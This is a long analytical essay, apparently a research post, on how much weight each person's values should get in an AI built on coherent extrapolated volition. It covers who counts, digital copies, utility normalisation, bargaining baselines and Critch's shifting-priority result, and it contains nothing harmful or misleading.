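Suppose Anna invests 200 kroner and quadruples it to 800, while Erik invests 100 and doubles it to 200. Strict egalitarians would split the 1,000 kroner equally. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not their luck, so they would give Anna two-thirds, her share of the investment. Libertarians would let her keep the 800 she produced.

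Cappelen and colleagues estimated from the students' proposals that 43.5% were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. The margins of error are large enough that either kind of egalitarian could be the largest group. A majority thought that contributions should count, but they disagreed about whether luck should count too. Not everyone followed their own principles, since 31% of the proposals left the other person with nothing.

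The pattern extends beyond students. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) studied more than 65,000 people and found that whether they accepted an inequality depended more on its source than on the cost of reducing it. Countries differed mainly over whether inequality due to luck is fair.

People might also reject equal weights in an AI if they think some people have earned more weight than others. But the experiments concern money, and weight in an AI is power over other people. Someone can think that a surgeon should earn ten times as much as a cleaner and still want each of them to have one vote. The quizzes also ranked students who had similar educations and would never meet again. People might resist a ranking more strongly if it permanently put their whole social class or nation at the bottom.

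### If everyone knew the same facts

Mill and Brennan both rely heavily on differences in knowledge, which CEV is meant to remove. Suppose a farmer opposes a dam because he thinks it will flood his village, and an engineer knows that it won't. If the AI works out what each would want knowing the facts, the farmer's extrapolated wishes already reflect what the engineer knows, so the engineer doesn't need extra weight. If the farmer still opposes the dam because he cares more about a wild river than about cheap electricity, the engineer's expertise doesn't show that the farmer is wrong.

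The argument for extra weight still applies where an AI uses people's judgements as they are. If developers ask people to rate medical answers, a pharmacist's view should count for more than a passer-by's on whether a dose is safe. But the pharmacist's expertise is no reason to give them more influence over whether the answer should be blunt or gentle. The argument might also apply if extrapolation works badly, because people who started with more knowledge might still end up with better-informed wishes.

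The remaining claim is that some people's values are better, as Mill implied when he included their wishes as well as their opinions. This claim is harder to test. Examiners can check an answer about the constitution against the text, but they need a standard of good values to mark someone's values. People who disagree about values will also disagree about that standard, so Estlund's objection is stronger here than it is for knowledge.

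### Extrapolating only the best people

A 2011 LessWrong post, *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, proposes that the AI extrapolate the values of only a small group of distinguished people. The author suggests living Nobel Prize winners, excluding Peace Prize winners to keep the choice politically neutral. They concede that including everyone is a focal point, but think Nobel winners would be one too if people had already decided to choose a small group.

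Part of the argument is practical. The AI might need detailed scans of everyone's brain, which could be impossibly expensive, and some people would refuse to be scanned. A small group with similar outlooks would also agree more often, so programmers might find it easier to build an AI that reached any conclusions. The author considers every delay dangerous because it gives less scrupulous programmers time to finish first.

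The author is more confident that Nobel winners would turn out kind after extrapolation than that humanity as a whole would. Rarer values, such as delight in understanding the real world, might also get lost if the AI looked for what billions of people have in common. The result might be harmless but dull, such as a future of nothing but pleasure. The author grants that a small group could fall under the influence of one person or ideology.

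Yudkowsky had already rejected weighting people by wisdom and kindness, because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". He didn't want the AI to defer to whoever considered themselves wiser, and he thought programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the AI would be taking over the world by proxy. He asked whether anyone would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do the same.

The post's author would prefer al-Qaeda's programmers to include everyone, but sees no inconsistency in choosing only Nobel winners. On this view, al-Qaeda's list would lead to worse results than including all of humanity, a list of Nobel winners would lead to better ones, and unfairness to the people left out matters very little compared with all the happiness and suffering at stake. This might persuade someone who already trusts the author's judgement. But al-Qaeda's programmers could defend their own list in the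 same way, so the argument gives rivals no reason to stop competing over who writes the list.

Commenters made the simpler objection that Nobel winners stand out mainly for their intelligence, and CEV already asks what people would want if they were smarter. Great scientists are not obviously kinder than other people. One commenter suggested that the Pope and the Dalai Lama are more conspicuous choices if the aim is good character. Another imagined aliens who make everyone name a moral spokesman for humanity and kill those who don't name the winner. Several people said they would name the Pope as a focal point, though some of them wouldn't want him to decide the future.

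The group would also be very unrepresentative. By 2025, women had won only about 4% of the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine. One commenter worried about relying on people with similar backgrounds and unusually large egos, which is similar to Estlund's concern about hidden biases.

A lottery would solve most of the practical problems without ranking anyone. The AI could extrapolate 1,000 people drawn at random, and everyone would have the same chance of inclusion. Small groups would often go unrepresented, though. If one person in 10,000 belongs to a particular ethnic or religious group, there is about a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 would include no one from that group.

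Other commenters wanted to leave out the worst people instead of selecting the best. One of them, wedrifid, did not want the AI to extrapolate psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and "jerks", because acting on their wishes might destroy everything wedrifid valued. An opponent called wedrifid a jerk, to show where that approach would lead. The opponent later argued that such people are a small minority whom the majority would overrule, so including them would be safe and nobody would have to decide who they are.

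Wedrifid replied that nobody knows this would be safe. More knowledge does not necessarily make people kinder, and nobody has specified how CEV would settle conflicts. Leaving people out also does not necessarily mean ignoring them, because those who remain may care about them. Wedrifid admitted that the ideal would be an AI that served wedrifid alone, and saw including others as a way to win their cooperation. It made sense to cooperate with people whose goals were compatible, but not with those who wanted to destroy what the others cared about.

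That reasoning lets each party exclude its enemies. It also brings back the problem of the outside option, because people with no weight have little to lose by fighting. They might still accept exclusion if they trusted the selected group. Someone who expects the Nobel winners' AI to provide 70% of what they want has no reason to fight for a 30% chance of getting everything. But the people whose values differ most from the group's are the least likely to trust it and have the most reason to want weight of their own.

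The post's author stresses that the selected group would only be a starting point, and might choose to include everyone later. Equal weighting could also change, since people's extrapolated wishes might favour giving more weight to the wise and kind. But to include everyone, a selected group would have to share control with people it had no need to consult. Belgium's Catholic majority had much less to lose, yet it kept its extra votes through two general strikes.

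## Who is counted as a person

Equal weighting doesn't determine how much weight each person gets until someone decides who counts as a person. Demographers estimate that about 109 billion people have died, and about eight billion are alive now. If everyone who has ever lived counted equally, the living would together have only about 7% of the weight. Each living person's weight would fall by more than 90%, compared with about a third for Belgian men with one vote when other men were given extra votes.

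Yudkowsky would count everyone alive when the AI starts, partly because the living can protest or withdraw their support. He expects people's extrapolated wishes to add anyone else who turns out to deserve a place. In 2004, he proposed letting the majority decide later whether chimpanzees should be citizens.

### Children and isolated peoples

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. The youngest children and members of isolated tribes who have never heard of AI cannot protest or withdraw support, so Yudkowsky needs other reasons to include both groups.

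He argues on Arbital that ignoring these people would be unkind, that including them keeps the boundary simple, that they will have to live in the future the AI shapes, and that their relatives might take offence. The point about relatives is a strong reason to include children, since billions of parents would object to leaving them out, but an isolated tribe's relatives usually know no more about AI than the tribe does. The point about the future applies equally to a baby born the day after the AI starts. If kindness is a reason to include someone, people who care about pigs can also use it to argue for including pigs.

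It is also unclear what a baby's extrapolated wishes would be. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2004 that a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. The plan for the baby to grow up comes from its genes and parents, so an AI that extrapolated only the baby's own mind might produce a very knowledgeable "super-infant". He had similar doubts about people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what others would consider rescue. He therefore wanted everyone's wishes to help decide how infants should grow up. But then other people would partly determine what a baby's share supports. If the AI imagined each child growing up as their parents intended, a couple with eight children would influence ten shares and a childless couple only two.

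Yudkowsky argues for counting isolated peoples with the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. Fred still wouldn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, so some of his wishes bear on its design. However, he would need years of education to form a view on most other choices, and Yudkowsky himself asks whether today's Fred would recognise the people he might become. The tribe's weight might go to imaginary descendants who share few of its values. But isolated peoples are so few that including them barely reduces anyone else's weight, and this may do more than any argument to keep them included.

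### The dead and the unborn

Yudkowsky thinks the wishes of the dead would be less alien than those of any other group he leaves out. Some of the dead contributed to the project, such as the mathematician I. J. Good, an early writer on superintelligent machines. But Yudkowsky sees no need to include the dead from the start, because the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". The AI can include Szilard later if most people's extrapolated wishes favour it.

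This explains why ignoring the dead is safe, but not why it is fair. People usually carry out a dead person's will even if nobody would notice a breach. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think past generations should very plausibly get some consideration, such as more than 1% of what humanity receives. That would give the dead a share of the benefits without giving them votes, which would let them outvote the living by more than thirteen to one. Giving them votes would also be difficult in practice, because nearly all of them left too little evidence for an AI to work out what they would want.

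People not yet born cannot protest being left out. Yudkowsky wants the AI to consider what people's descendants would predictably want, but he gives those descendants no weight of their own. The case for counting them is that they will live with the results longest and may greatly outnumber everyone alive today. But who they will be depends on what the AI does, so an AI that counted them could choose whose wishes it follows.

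A commenter on the LessWrong post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested counting everyone who could possibly exist, which would avoid that circle. The post's author replied that someone would first have to define which possible minds are human. If the designers counted every mind close enough to some typical human, they could get any result they liked by choosing which human to call typical.

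### Animals

Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. People might be wrong to think that animals deserve weight, and including them from the start could make the mistake permanent. Extrapolated animals might want something terrible, such as to rule over other animals that suffer. And people who don't care about animals might think it unfair to give animals weight, when those who do care can use their own influence to protect them.

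He then notes that the first two reasons would equally allow an AI project to leave out the rest of humanity, because its members might be wrong to include other people, and those people might also want something terrible. His case therefore depends on the third reason and on the fact that animals neither support the project nor get angry about it. He still expects animals to do well. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once an AI could give them almost anything else, so even a small minority that cared strongly should be able to prevent it.

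Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, compares an AI that extrapolates only human values to one that extrapolates only men's. Men might turn out to care about women as much as themselves after enough thought, but women would be unwise to rely on it. Moret thinks animals face a greater risk, because people already make them suffer in factory farms for the sake of taste. If humans settled other planets, they might spread that suffering or create new kinds, for example in simulations. Designers also cannot leave the AI to decide whom to include, because it needs to know whose wishes to extrapolate before it can begin. Moret accepts that other considerations could outweigh these.

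Electorates sometimes admit outsiders. Swiss men refused women the national vote by about two to one in 1959, then granted it by about two to one in 1971. But Swiss women, unlike animals, could argue and march, and in some cantons they already voted in local elections. Admitting them also reduced each man's weight only by half. There are about three chickens alive for every person, so equal weight for chickens alone would leave humanity with about a quarter of the total. Giving each animal less weight than a person would avoid this, but it would no longer be equal weighting.

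### Artificial minds

In the 2025 LessWrong exchange, one commenter asked whether a CEV that was half human and half spider would be an improvement, given what spiders do to their prey. Another shared that doubt but wanted human-like minds to be sources of values in their own right, whatever they were made of. This second commenter's rough test was whether a being would fit into Star Trek's Federation, a union of many intelligent species. The commenter argued that if only a quarter of a society's thinking, feeling members were human, it would clearly be wrong for an AI in charge to count the others' values only as far as humans cared about them. The commenter accepted that a list limited to humans might be the only one people could agree on, but still thought it unjust.

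Yudkowsky would not count every intelligent being in the universe because many might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's, humans can add them later, and they aren't here to protest. The last reason would not exclude an AI that people depended on and that could refuse to cooperate. In a footnote, the defender of equal weighting in the 2025 exchange allowed that the natural coalition might include powerful AI systems as well as humans. That standard could include a powerful AI that felt nothing and would exclude a digital mind that suffered but could not refuse to work.

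*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from moral status instead of power. It discusses two earlier principles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Under these, if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came to exist affects their moral status. An accurate digital copy of a person's brain would then have the same moral status as the person, if it had the same experiences. Equal moral status does not by itself require equal votes, but anyone who denies the copy a vote needs a reason other than lower moral status.

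### How simple the list is

Yudkowsky calls "the people who are still alive" a simple and obvious boundary, but someone who learned about equality from elections might find "every adult" more obvious. A commenter on *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong post about digital copies of people, observed that no electorate includes every human being. Countries exclude children and usually foreigners. It is also not always clear who is alive. Yudkowsky would include people frozen after legal death if later technology could revive them, and nobody yet knows whom a very capable AI could revive.

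A commenter in the 2025 exchange gave a better defence of the boundary. Vegans could demand weight for animals, ancestor-worshippers for the dead, and Mormons infinite weight for God. If each group refused to join until its demand was met, there would be no agreement and the powerful would decide.

Counting all living humans has the advantage that, until AIs can bargain for themselves, the list includes everyone who can refuse to take part. A shorter list would need a test of who is powerful enough to include, and people would dispute that too. This is a practical reason to include powerless people even if their own protests would achieve nothing. However, the list is simple only as long as each person has one body.

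### Copies

If someone could scan a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer, they could copy the resulting mind, often called an upload, like any other file. If one of *n* persons becomes *k* copies and every copy counts, that person's share rises from 1/*n* to

*k*/(*n* − 1 + *k*).

If one of ten persons runs as five copies and each copy counts as a person, that person's combined share rises from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%, and each of the other nine falls to about 7%. If the other nine also run as five copies each, everyone's share returns to 10%, but they have all paid for the extra hardware.

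*Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* imagines a Dr. Evil who learns that his rivals will start CEV in a week. He uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, giving each a slightly different experience so that the AI will count them separately. The copies are similar enough that he can compress them to fit his storage. The rest of humanity keeps less than 1% of the weight. A commenter pointed out that this could happen without bad intent. A scientist might split into trillions of copies to test different hypotheses, planning to merge them afterwards, and the AI might start before the merge.

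Shulman and Bostrom expect similar trouble in ordinary democracies, where a digital majority could take control of taxes and property rights. They think that even if the new people were human, and anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would soon limit the number. In their 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

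### Remedies and who would reopen them

Designers could count only people who were alive on a fixed date. This would stop Dr. Evil from gaining weight by uploading copies of himself, provided the date came before uploading was possible. But a commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* asked why any particular date would be fair. Choosing 2000 instead of 1900, for example, would favour groups whose share of the population grew between those years.

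Another commenter proposed ignoring only deliberate changes in population, much as an heir who kills the other heirs usually loses the inheritance. Someone replied that nobody wants to add a few million Carthaginians to make up for the people Rome killed. The commenter answered that Rome had not destroyed Carthage to gain weight in CEV, and that societies eventually forgive such things. Applying the rule would therefore require someone to judge motives and decide how long a crime should matter.

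People born after the register closed would want to reopen it. If it closed in 2030 and was still used to govern an AI in 2060, more than a third of the world's people would be missing from it. Groups that gained from the old count would have a reason to keep it, as with India's frozen seat shares.

Another remedy, proposed in *3. Uploading*, is to give each original biological person one vote, which their copies share. If one of ten people became five copies, those copies would still have 10% of the vote between them, or 2% each, so nobody could gain votes by copying themselves. Dearnaley and Herd, in *After Alignment*, discuss this rule as part of a system in which AIs and animals have no votes. Dearnaley had assumed for several years that AIs would have more weight than humans, in proportion to the logarithm of their intelligence.

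If five copies of one person share a single vote, the copies would have the strongest reason to reopen the rule. After thirty years apart, they might have different jobs, friends and beliefs, but each would still have a fifth of a neighbour's vote. The three-fifths clause in the US Constitution is a discouraging precedent for counting people as fractions. *3. Uploading* argues that an advanced society cannot tolerate even a few angry people with the skill to sabotage it. A commenter replied that uploads who caused trouble could be switched off or copied less often. In that case, the rule might last because its opponents were afraid to object. The rule also doesn't cover artificial minds that were not copied from a human.

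Limits on copying would allow every copy to have a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making people set aside enough money to support each new mind, or issuing a fixed number of permits. The limits would have to be strict, because a million digital people doubling in number every year would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 years. Shulman and Bostrom think enforcement would require the ability to inspect privately owned computers. They also suggest restricting the political power of illegal copies, which would reduce the incentive to make them but penalise the copies for something their makers did.

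Companies that wanted cheap digital workers would press for looser limits on copying, as would uploads who wanted to reproduce. Governments would also be tempted to loosen the limits, because a country that allowed more copying than its neighbours would gain weight relative to them. The allocation of permits could also be disputed, since whoever received more of them could create more votes.

Designers could also require proof that each voter is a distinct person. An iris scan can stop a human from registering twice. But hundreds of millions of people have no official identity documents, and an isolated tribe would not come forward to be scanned. A strict requirement could therefore exclude the powerless people Yudkowsky wanted to include.

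For uploads, the test would also have to specify how different two minds must be to count separately. Designers could give less weight to voters who closely resemble one another, but someone making copies to gain votes could evade this by changing the copies' favourite colours but not their politics. The rule might instead reduce the weight of an honest religious community whose members thought alike. Anyone who failed the test would want it revised, and so would anyone who distrusted the examiners.

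Shulman and Bostrom consider how an agreement that protects humans could last even when digital minds greatly outnumber them. People could create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. Humans might need only a small share of resources, since 0.01% of an enormously richer world could give them 90% or more of what they want. But Shulman and Bostrom recognise that designing minds to consent may be objectionable in itself. Parents teach children their values, but many people would object if parents engineered an embryo to support a particular constitution. The agreement would then survive because its supporters had manufactured enough voters to protect it, as Dr. Evil did.

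## How equal weights can give unequal influence

Even if people agreed on who counts and gave each person a weight of 1, some could still end up with far more influence than others. How much influence a weight of 1 gives someone depends on the scale used to compare preferences and on what happens if people fail to agree. When people hold different beliefs, it can also depend on whose predictions come true.

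### Putting preferences on one scale

An AI that adds up people's scores first has to put them on a common scale. Suppose Ann and Ben score four options from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum on the 0-to-1 scale | Sum with equal standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.25 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Four | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.27 |

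Option one wins on the 0-to-1 scale. The last column instead equalises people's standard deviations, which measure how widely each person's scores spread around their average. Ann's standard deviation is 0.5 and Ben's is about 0.39. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation multiplies Ann's by 2 and Ben's by about 2.54, and option two wins. Ann and Ben have equal weights in both columns and their preferences don't change, but the choice of scale determines which of them gets their preferred option.

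Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, supported the 0-to-1 scale in the way that May's theorem supports majority rule. They weakened Arrow's conditions, which no method of combining rankings can satisfy together, mainly by letting society's choice between two options depend on how strongly people prefer one to the other. The only rule that satisfies all the weakened conditions is to put everyone's scores on a 0-to-1 scale and add them up.

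Under this rule, adding or removing an option that nobody would choose can change the result, as Arrow noticed in 1951 and *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) explains. Suppose Ann and Ben learn of a fifth option. For Ann, it is as far below option two as option two is below option one. Ben likes it no more than option three. Both prefer option two to it, so the fifth option cannot win. But it becomes the new zero on Ann's scale, which raises her score for option two to 0.5. Option two now beats option one by 1.5 to 1.1. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's weight.

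In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) looked for the scale that gives everyone an "equal say". They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and gives each theory some weight, but they think their arguments also apply to combining different people's preferences.

They object that the 0-to-1 scale favours people who divide actions simply into right and wrong. In their example, one moral theory forbids every lie, while another ranks outcomes from ten billion lives of agony up to ten billion happy lives. On the 0-to-1 scale, a lie lowers the score under the first theory by a full point, but saving a life raises the score under the second by only about one twenty-billionth of a point. If one person held the first view and eight billion people held the second, a lie that saved one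 life would add about 0.4 points to the total and subtract 1, so the AI would tell the truth and let someone die.

Equalising standard deviations reduces this advantage because it divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, which is large for people whose scores all lie at the extremes. Ann, who scores everything 0 or 1, therefore does worse on this scale.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two arguments for it. One is that a person who is indifferent among all the options has no effect on how the sum ranks them, so a person's say could be measured by how far their scores are from complete indifference. With two options, each person's pair of scores is a point on a graph, and people who score both options the same lie on the diagonal. A point's distance from the diagonal is proportional to the standard deviation of that person's scores, and the same relationship holds with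 more options. However, this assumes ordinary straight-line distance. If distance is instead the largest change in any one score needed to reach indifference, the argument supports the 0-to-1 scale. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance is not obviously the right measure.

The other argument is based on how much a person would gain from a little extra weight. This depends on how often the extra weight would change the decision and how much better the new decision would be for that person. If the expected gain is made equal for everyone, people's scores again end up with equal standard deviations. If we count only how often the decision would change, as Penrose did for votes, we get another scale, which makes the average gap between a person's scores for two randomly chosen options the same for everyone.

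The result of equalizing standard deviations also depends on how people count the options. If options two and three each came in five almost identical versions, Ben's standard deviation would rise to about 0.47 while Ann's stayed at 0.5, and option one would win again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues respond by weighting each option by the probability that a decision-maker would have given it before learning anything about the world. But people may disagree about those probabilities too.

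Designers also have to choose between rescaling people's scores for each decision and rescaling them once for all decisions. If an AI rescales for each decision, nobody can show that one decision matters more to them than another. Carol, the villager who badly wanted a library, would score it 1 and the sports hall 0. Her two neighbours would do the reverse, so the hall would win by 2 points to 1, just as in a vote. Rescaling for each decision can also produce cycles like the ones Condorcet described. Rescaling once avoids both problems but requires an estimate of how people would score every option the AI might ever face.

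Some economists base the scale on people's circumstances instead of on statistics. Fleurbaey and Zuber proposed one on which a little extra money is worth the same to everyone at the poverty line. Ideally, the scale would have a true common unit, a change that raised everyone's score by the same amount, whatever they already had. But *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* shows that if people's preferences differ too much, no way of scoring them provides such a unit.

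*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that a common scale stops people from outweighing others by reporting enormous scores. Subtler lies still work. With equal standard deviations, for example, Ann can pretend to like only option one. Her reported scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have a smaller standard deviation than her true scores, so each point counts for more, and option one beats option two by 2.56 to 2.54. According to the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every efficient normalisation is open to lying unless it makes one party a dictator. An AI that relied on surveys would have this problem, unlike one that could work out people's wishes without asking.

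### Where the bargaining starts

Drawing lots needs no common scale and gives nobody a reason to lie. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove the second point for a model of AI training in which a randomly chosen person's preferences decide how the AI behaves. Your answers matter only if you are chosen, in which case you want the AI to know your real preferences.

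Either of the sums in the table would leave someone worse off than a coin toss would. If Ann and Ben toss a coin and the winner chooses, each has at least an even chance of getting their favourite and so expects at least 0.5 on their own 0-to-1 scale. Option two gives Ann 0, and option one gives Ben 0.1. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) raises this problem for scales with equal standard deviations. A compromise should leave every party expecting to gain, but these scales sometimes leave one expecting to lose.

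Bargaining theory avoids this by first fixing what each party gets without a deal, then looking for improvements. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains. It needs no common scale, because doubling all of Ann's scores doubles every product without changing their order. But the result depends heavily on what each party would get without a deal. Suppose two people are dividing £100 and care only about the money. If neither would get anything without a deal, the Nash solution gives them £50 each. If one of them would get £40 anyway, that person receives £70.

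The random-dictator baseline gives everyone the same chance of deciding everything if talks fail, which is meant to make the fallback equal. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, use a version of it to develop Bostrom's parliamentary model. Delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Under majority rule, 51 delegates out of 100 could ignore the other 49. In the lottery, an option with only a few votes could still win, so the majority has a reason to offer small groups a compromise they can accept. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know this when they bargain.

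Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* points out that this protection for minorities can give some of them enormous power. It imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves to suffer as much as possible. The heretics' delegates have to bargain as if the fanatics might win the lottery. To avoid even a small chance of the worst punishment, they would accept the certainty of a milder one, which could still be horrific.

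Yudkowsky put numbers on a simple version. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this would be 100 times as bad for the other 99% as the best future would be good. If the best future is worth 1 to them and nothing at all is worth 0, then without a deal they expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

They would therefore surrender the entire future in return for a result worth nothing to them, since 0 is better than −0.01.

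The fanatics have the same chance of becoming dictator as anyone else. Their extra power comes from the assumption that an AI can make people suffer far more than it can make them flourish. If hell were only 50 times as bad as flourishing is good, the other 99% would expect 0.49 of the value of the future without a deal, so the fanatics could take about half of it. A lone fanatic among eight billion people would need a hell about eight billion times as bad. Cederborg doubts that this requirement would protect anyone, because a sufficiently clever AI could always think of something worse.

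The problem can also arise in small groups. A reviewer of Cederborg's post gave the example of five people, one of them a sadist, with a choice between cake and spanking. If a lottery picks who decides, the sadist has a one-in-five chance. The lottery's expected value for each of the other four is zero if a spanking is only four times as bad as the cake is good.

The fanatics get this power from the baseline. Adding up scores would not give it to them, because on a 0-to-1 scale, 99 people who want the best future easily outweigh one who wants hell. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this danger was more than enough reason not to use the baseline. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

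As a baseline, equal shares of resources are safer than equal chances of total control only if rules prevent people from using their shares to hurt others. If the 1% who are fanatics can do 100 times as much harm with a given amount of resources as others can do good with it, the other 99% use their shares to produce 0.99 units of value and the fanatics use theirs to destroy 1.00. The arithmetic is the same as for equal chances of total control.

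The baseline could instead be that the AI does nothing. That removes the threat of hell, but if every deal needs everyone's consent, people who hate to see others happy can veto every improvement. The 99% again get nothing from the AI, although they keep what they already have. This baseline also preserves existing inequalities, so rich people would start the talks with much more than poor people.

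Cederborg also worries that if designers replace the imaginary lottery with voting, any solid majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else. The lottery gives too much power to a small group that wants to cause great harm. Under both systems, people have almost no control over how an AI uses other people's wishes about them.

Cederborg therefore proposes that an AI should ignore a preference about any person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or that person approves of counting it. Fanatics could then no longer threaten heretics with hell, because the AI would disregard the wish to punish heretics. He thinks every version of CEV needs some change of this kind, and that the resulting AI would no longer do what a group wants.

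To apply the rule, an AI must decide whom each preference is about. Suppose Steve wants to dump waste in a river. His neighbours' wish to stop him is partly about Steve, has nothing to do with his well-being, and is one he won't approve of. An AI following the rule would ignore their wish and let Steve poison the river. It could instead treat the wish as being about the river, but then the fanatics might say that their own wish is about justice.

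Wojtowicz and colleagues study a different safeguard, in which an AI maximises a weighted sum of people's welfare but limits the harm to any individual or group. This does not require sorting preferences by subject. Designers would still have to decide how much harm is too much and choose a baseline to measure it against.

### When people believe different things

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied parties who have different goals and different beliefs about what will happen, but want to build a machine that serves them all. He assumed they would look for a Pareto optimal policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for another. Each party judges the policy by its own beliefs. Critch proved that such a policy must give more priority over time to whichever party better predicts what the machine observes.

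In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half the cake at 20 points, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

If the robot always gives Alice and Bob equal weight, it cuts the cake in half and each gets 20 points. But both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 points. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that no robot with fixed weights, equal or unequal, can give both an expected 27.

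A party's priority is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to everything the machine has observed. Suppose two parties start with equal weights, and the first gives an event a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.2. If the event happens, their priorities become 80:20. After a second event to which they gave the same probabilities, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.04, or about 94:6. After ten such events, the first party has about a million times the priority of the second.

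The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for adjusting confidence in rival theories as evidence comes in. But here the evidence also changes whose wishes the machine follows. Critch suggests that, from the inside, this process might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

He also describes it as settling a bet. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Each would gladly accept less priority if wrong in exchange for more if right. If the two start with equal weights and no horsemen appear, Alice's priority falls from 50% to about 11% in a day.

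The effect disappears if everyone starts with the same beliefs. In that case, Harsanyi's theorem applies and the weights stay fixed, as *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) notes. The problem can still arise under CEV, even though CEV asks what people would want if they knew the same facts, because people would have to agree to it before the AI had extrapolated anyone. A church might be sure that extrapolation would confirm its faith, while atheists were sure it would not. Each group could then ask for extra weight on the condition that it turned out to be right.

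Giving priority to better predictors resembles weighting by merit. Unlike Mill's proposal, though, it doesn't need everyone to accept a ranking that puts some people below others, because all the parties expect to gain. Someone with a better education or better data would probably still win more of the bets.

Critch's result also assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Bob may have seen evidence that Alice hasn't, and she might give up some weight in return for learning it. Parties may also misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do alone. Critch lists these as problems for later work, along with the problem that a deal can be Pareto optimal but unacceptable, as when a policy serves Alice and ignores Bob.

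There is a good argument against letting a machine settle such bets at all. Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, the bet produces 30 points in total, while cutting it in half produces 40. Alice and Bob both favour the bet only because they disagree about the odds, and they can't both be right. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and some think society need not respect it.

*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) examines a rule that averages people's beliefs and then adds up their scores on a 0-to-1 scale. Alice's and Bob's beliefs average to a 50% chance of each colour, so the robot cuts the cake in half and their weights stay equal.

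Averaging can waste information, though. Suppose three horses run a race, and one person knows only that the first horse lost while another knows only that the second did. Together they know that the third horse won, but averaging their probabilities gives it only a 50% chance. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives the right answer, because any horse that either person has ruled out gets a probability of zero.

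*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that, in almost every case, a society that meets two conditions about respecting agreement among individuals can give positive weight to only one person. It can respect everyone's preferences under both conditions only if they all start with the same probabilities. Designers therefore have to choose between honouring what people with different beliefs agree to in advance and keeping their weights equal afterwards.

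People may not accept shifting priorities once they see the results. Critch and Russell think that making the bets explicit could help negotiations succeed, provided the parties remain "willing to uphold the contract" after the bets are settled. A party that loses has a reason to break the contract. Suppose each of two parties has an even chance of winning a fight that would destroy half the prize. Each can expect 25% of the original prize from fighting, so by the walk-away condition both accept an equal agreement. But if priority works like a share of the prize, a party whose priority falls to 20% would do better by fighting. It might stay anyway if its mistake made it doubt its chances of winning, or if the AI had become too powerful to resist.

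People who agreed to equal weights might also feel cheated if nobody had told them that an efficient agreement could take away most of their influence. Designers could avoid this by fixing the weights and letting people make their own bets. Alice and Bob could each take half the cake and stake it on the colour, which would give them the same expected 27 points, and the loser would have knowingly accepted the risk. But people can't split a law or a climate and bet their halves, so in many decisions an AI might make, fixing the weights would mean losing gains that both sides expected.

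A minimum priority for each party would be a compromise, but it might not protect what people care about. If Bob's priority could never fall below 25%, a red cake would still go entirely to Alice, because the robot would value that at 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 points, compared with 20 for cutting the cake in half. To guarantee Bob a slice, the minimum would have to be more than a third. The robot would then always cut the cake in half, so Alice and Bob could no longer bet on its color.

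## Weights in AI systems built so far

Developers of today's language models seldom write down how much each person's values should count, but their training methods weight people anyway, mostly according to who supplies the data.

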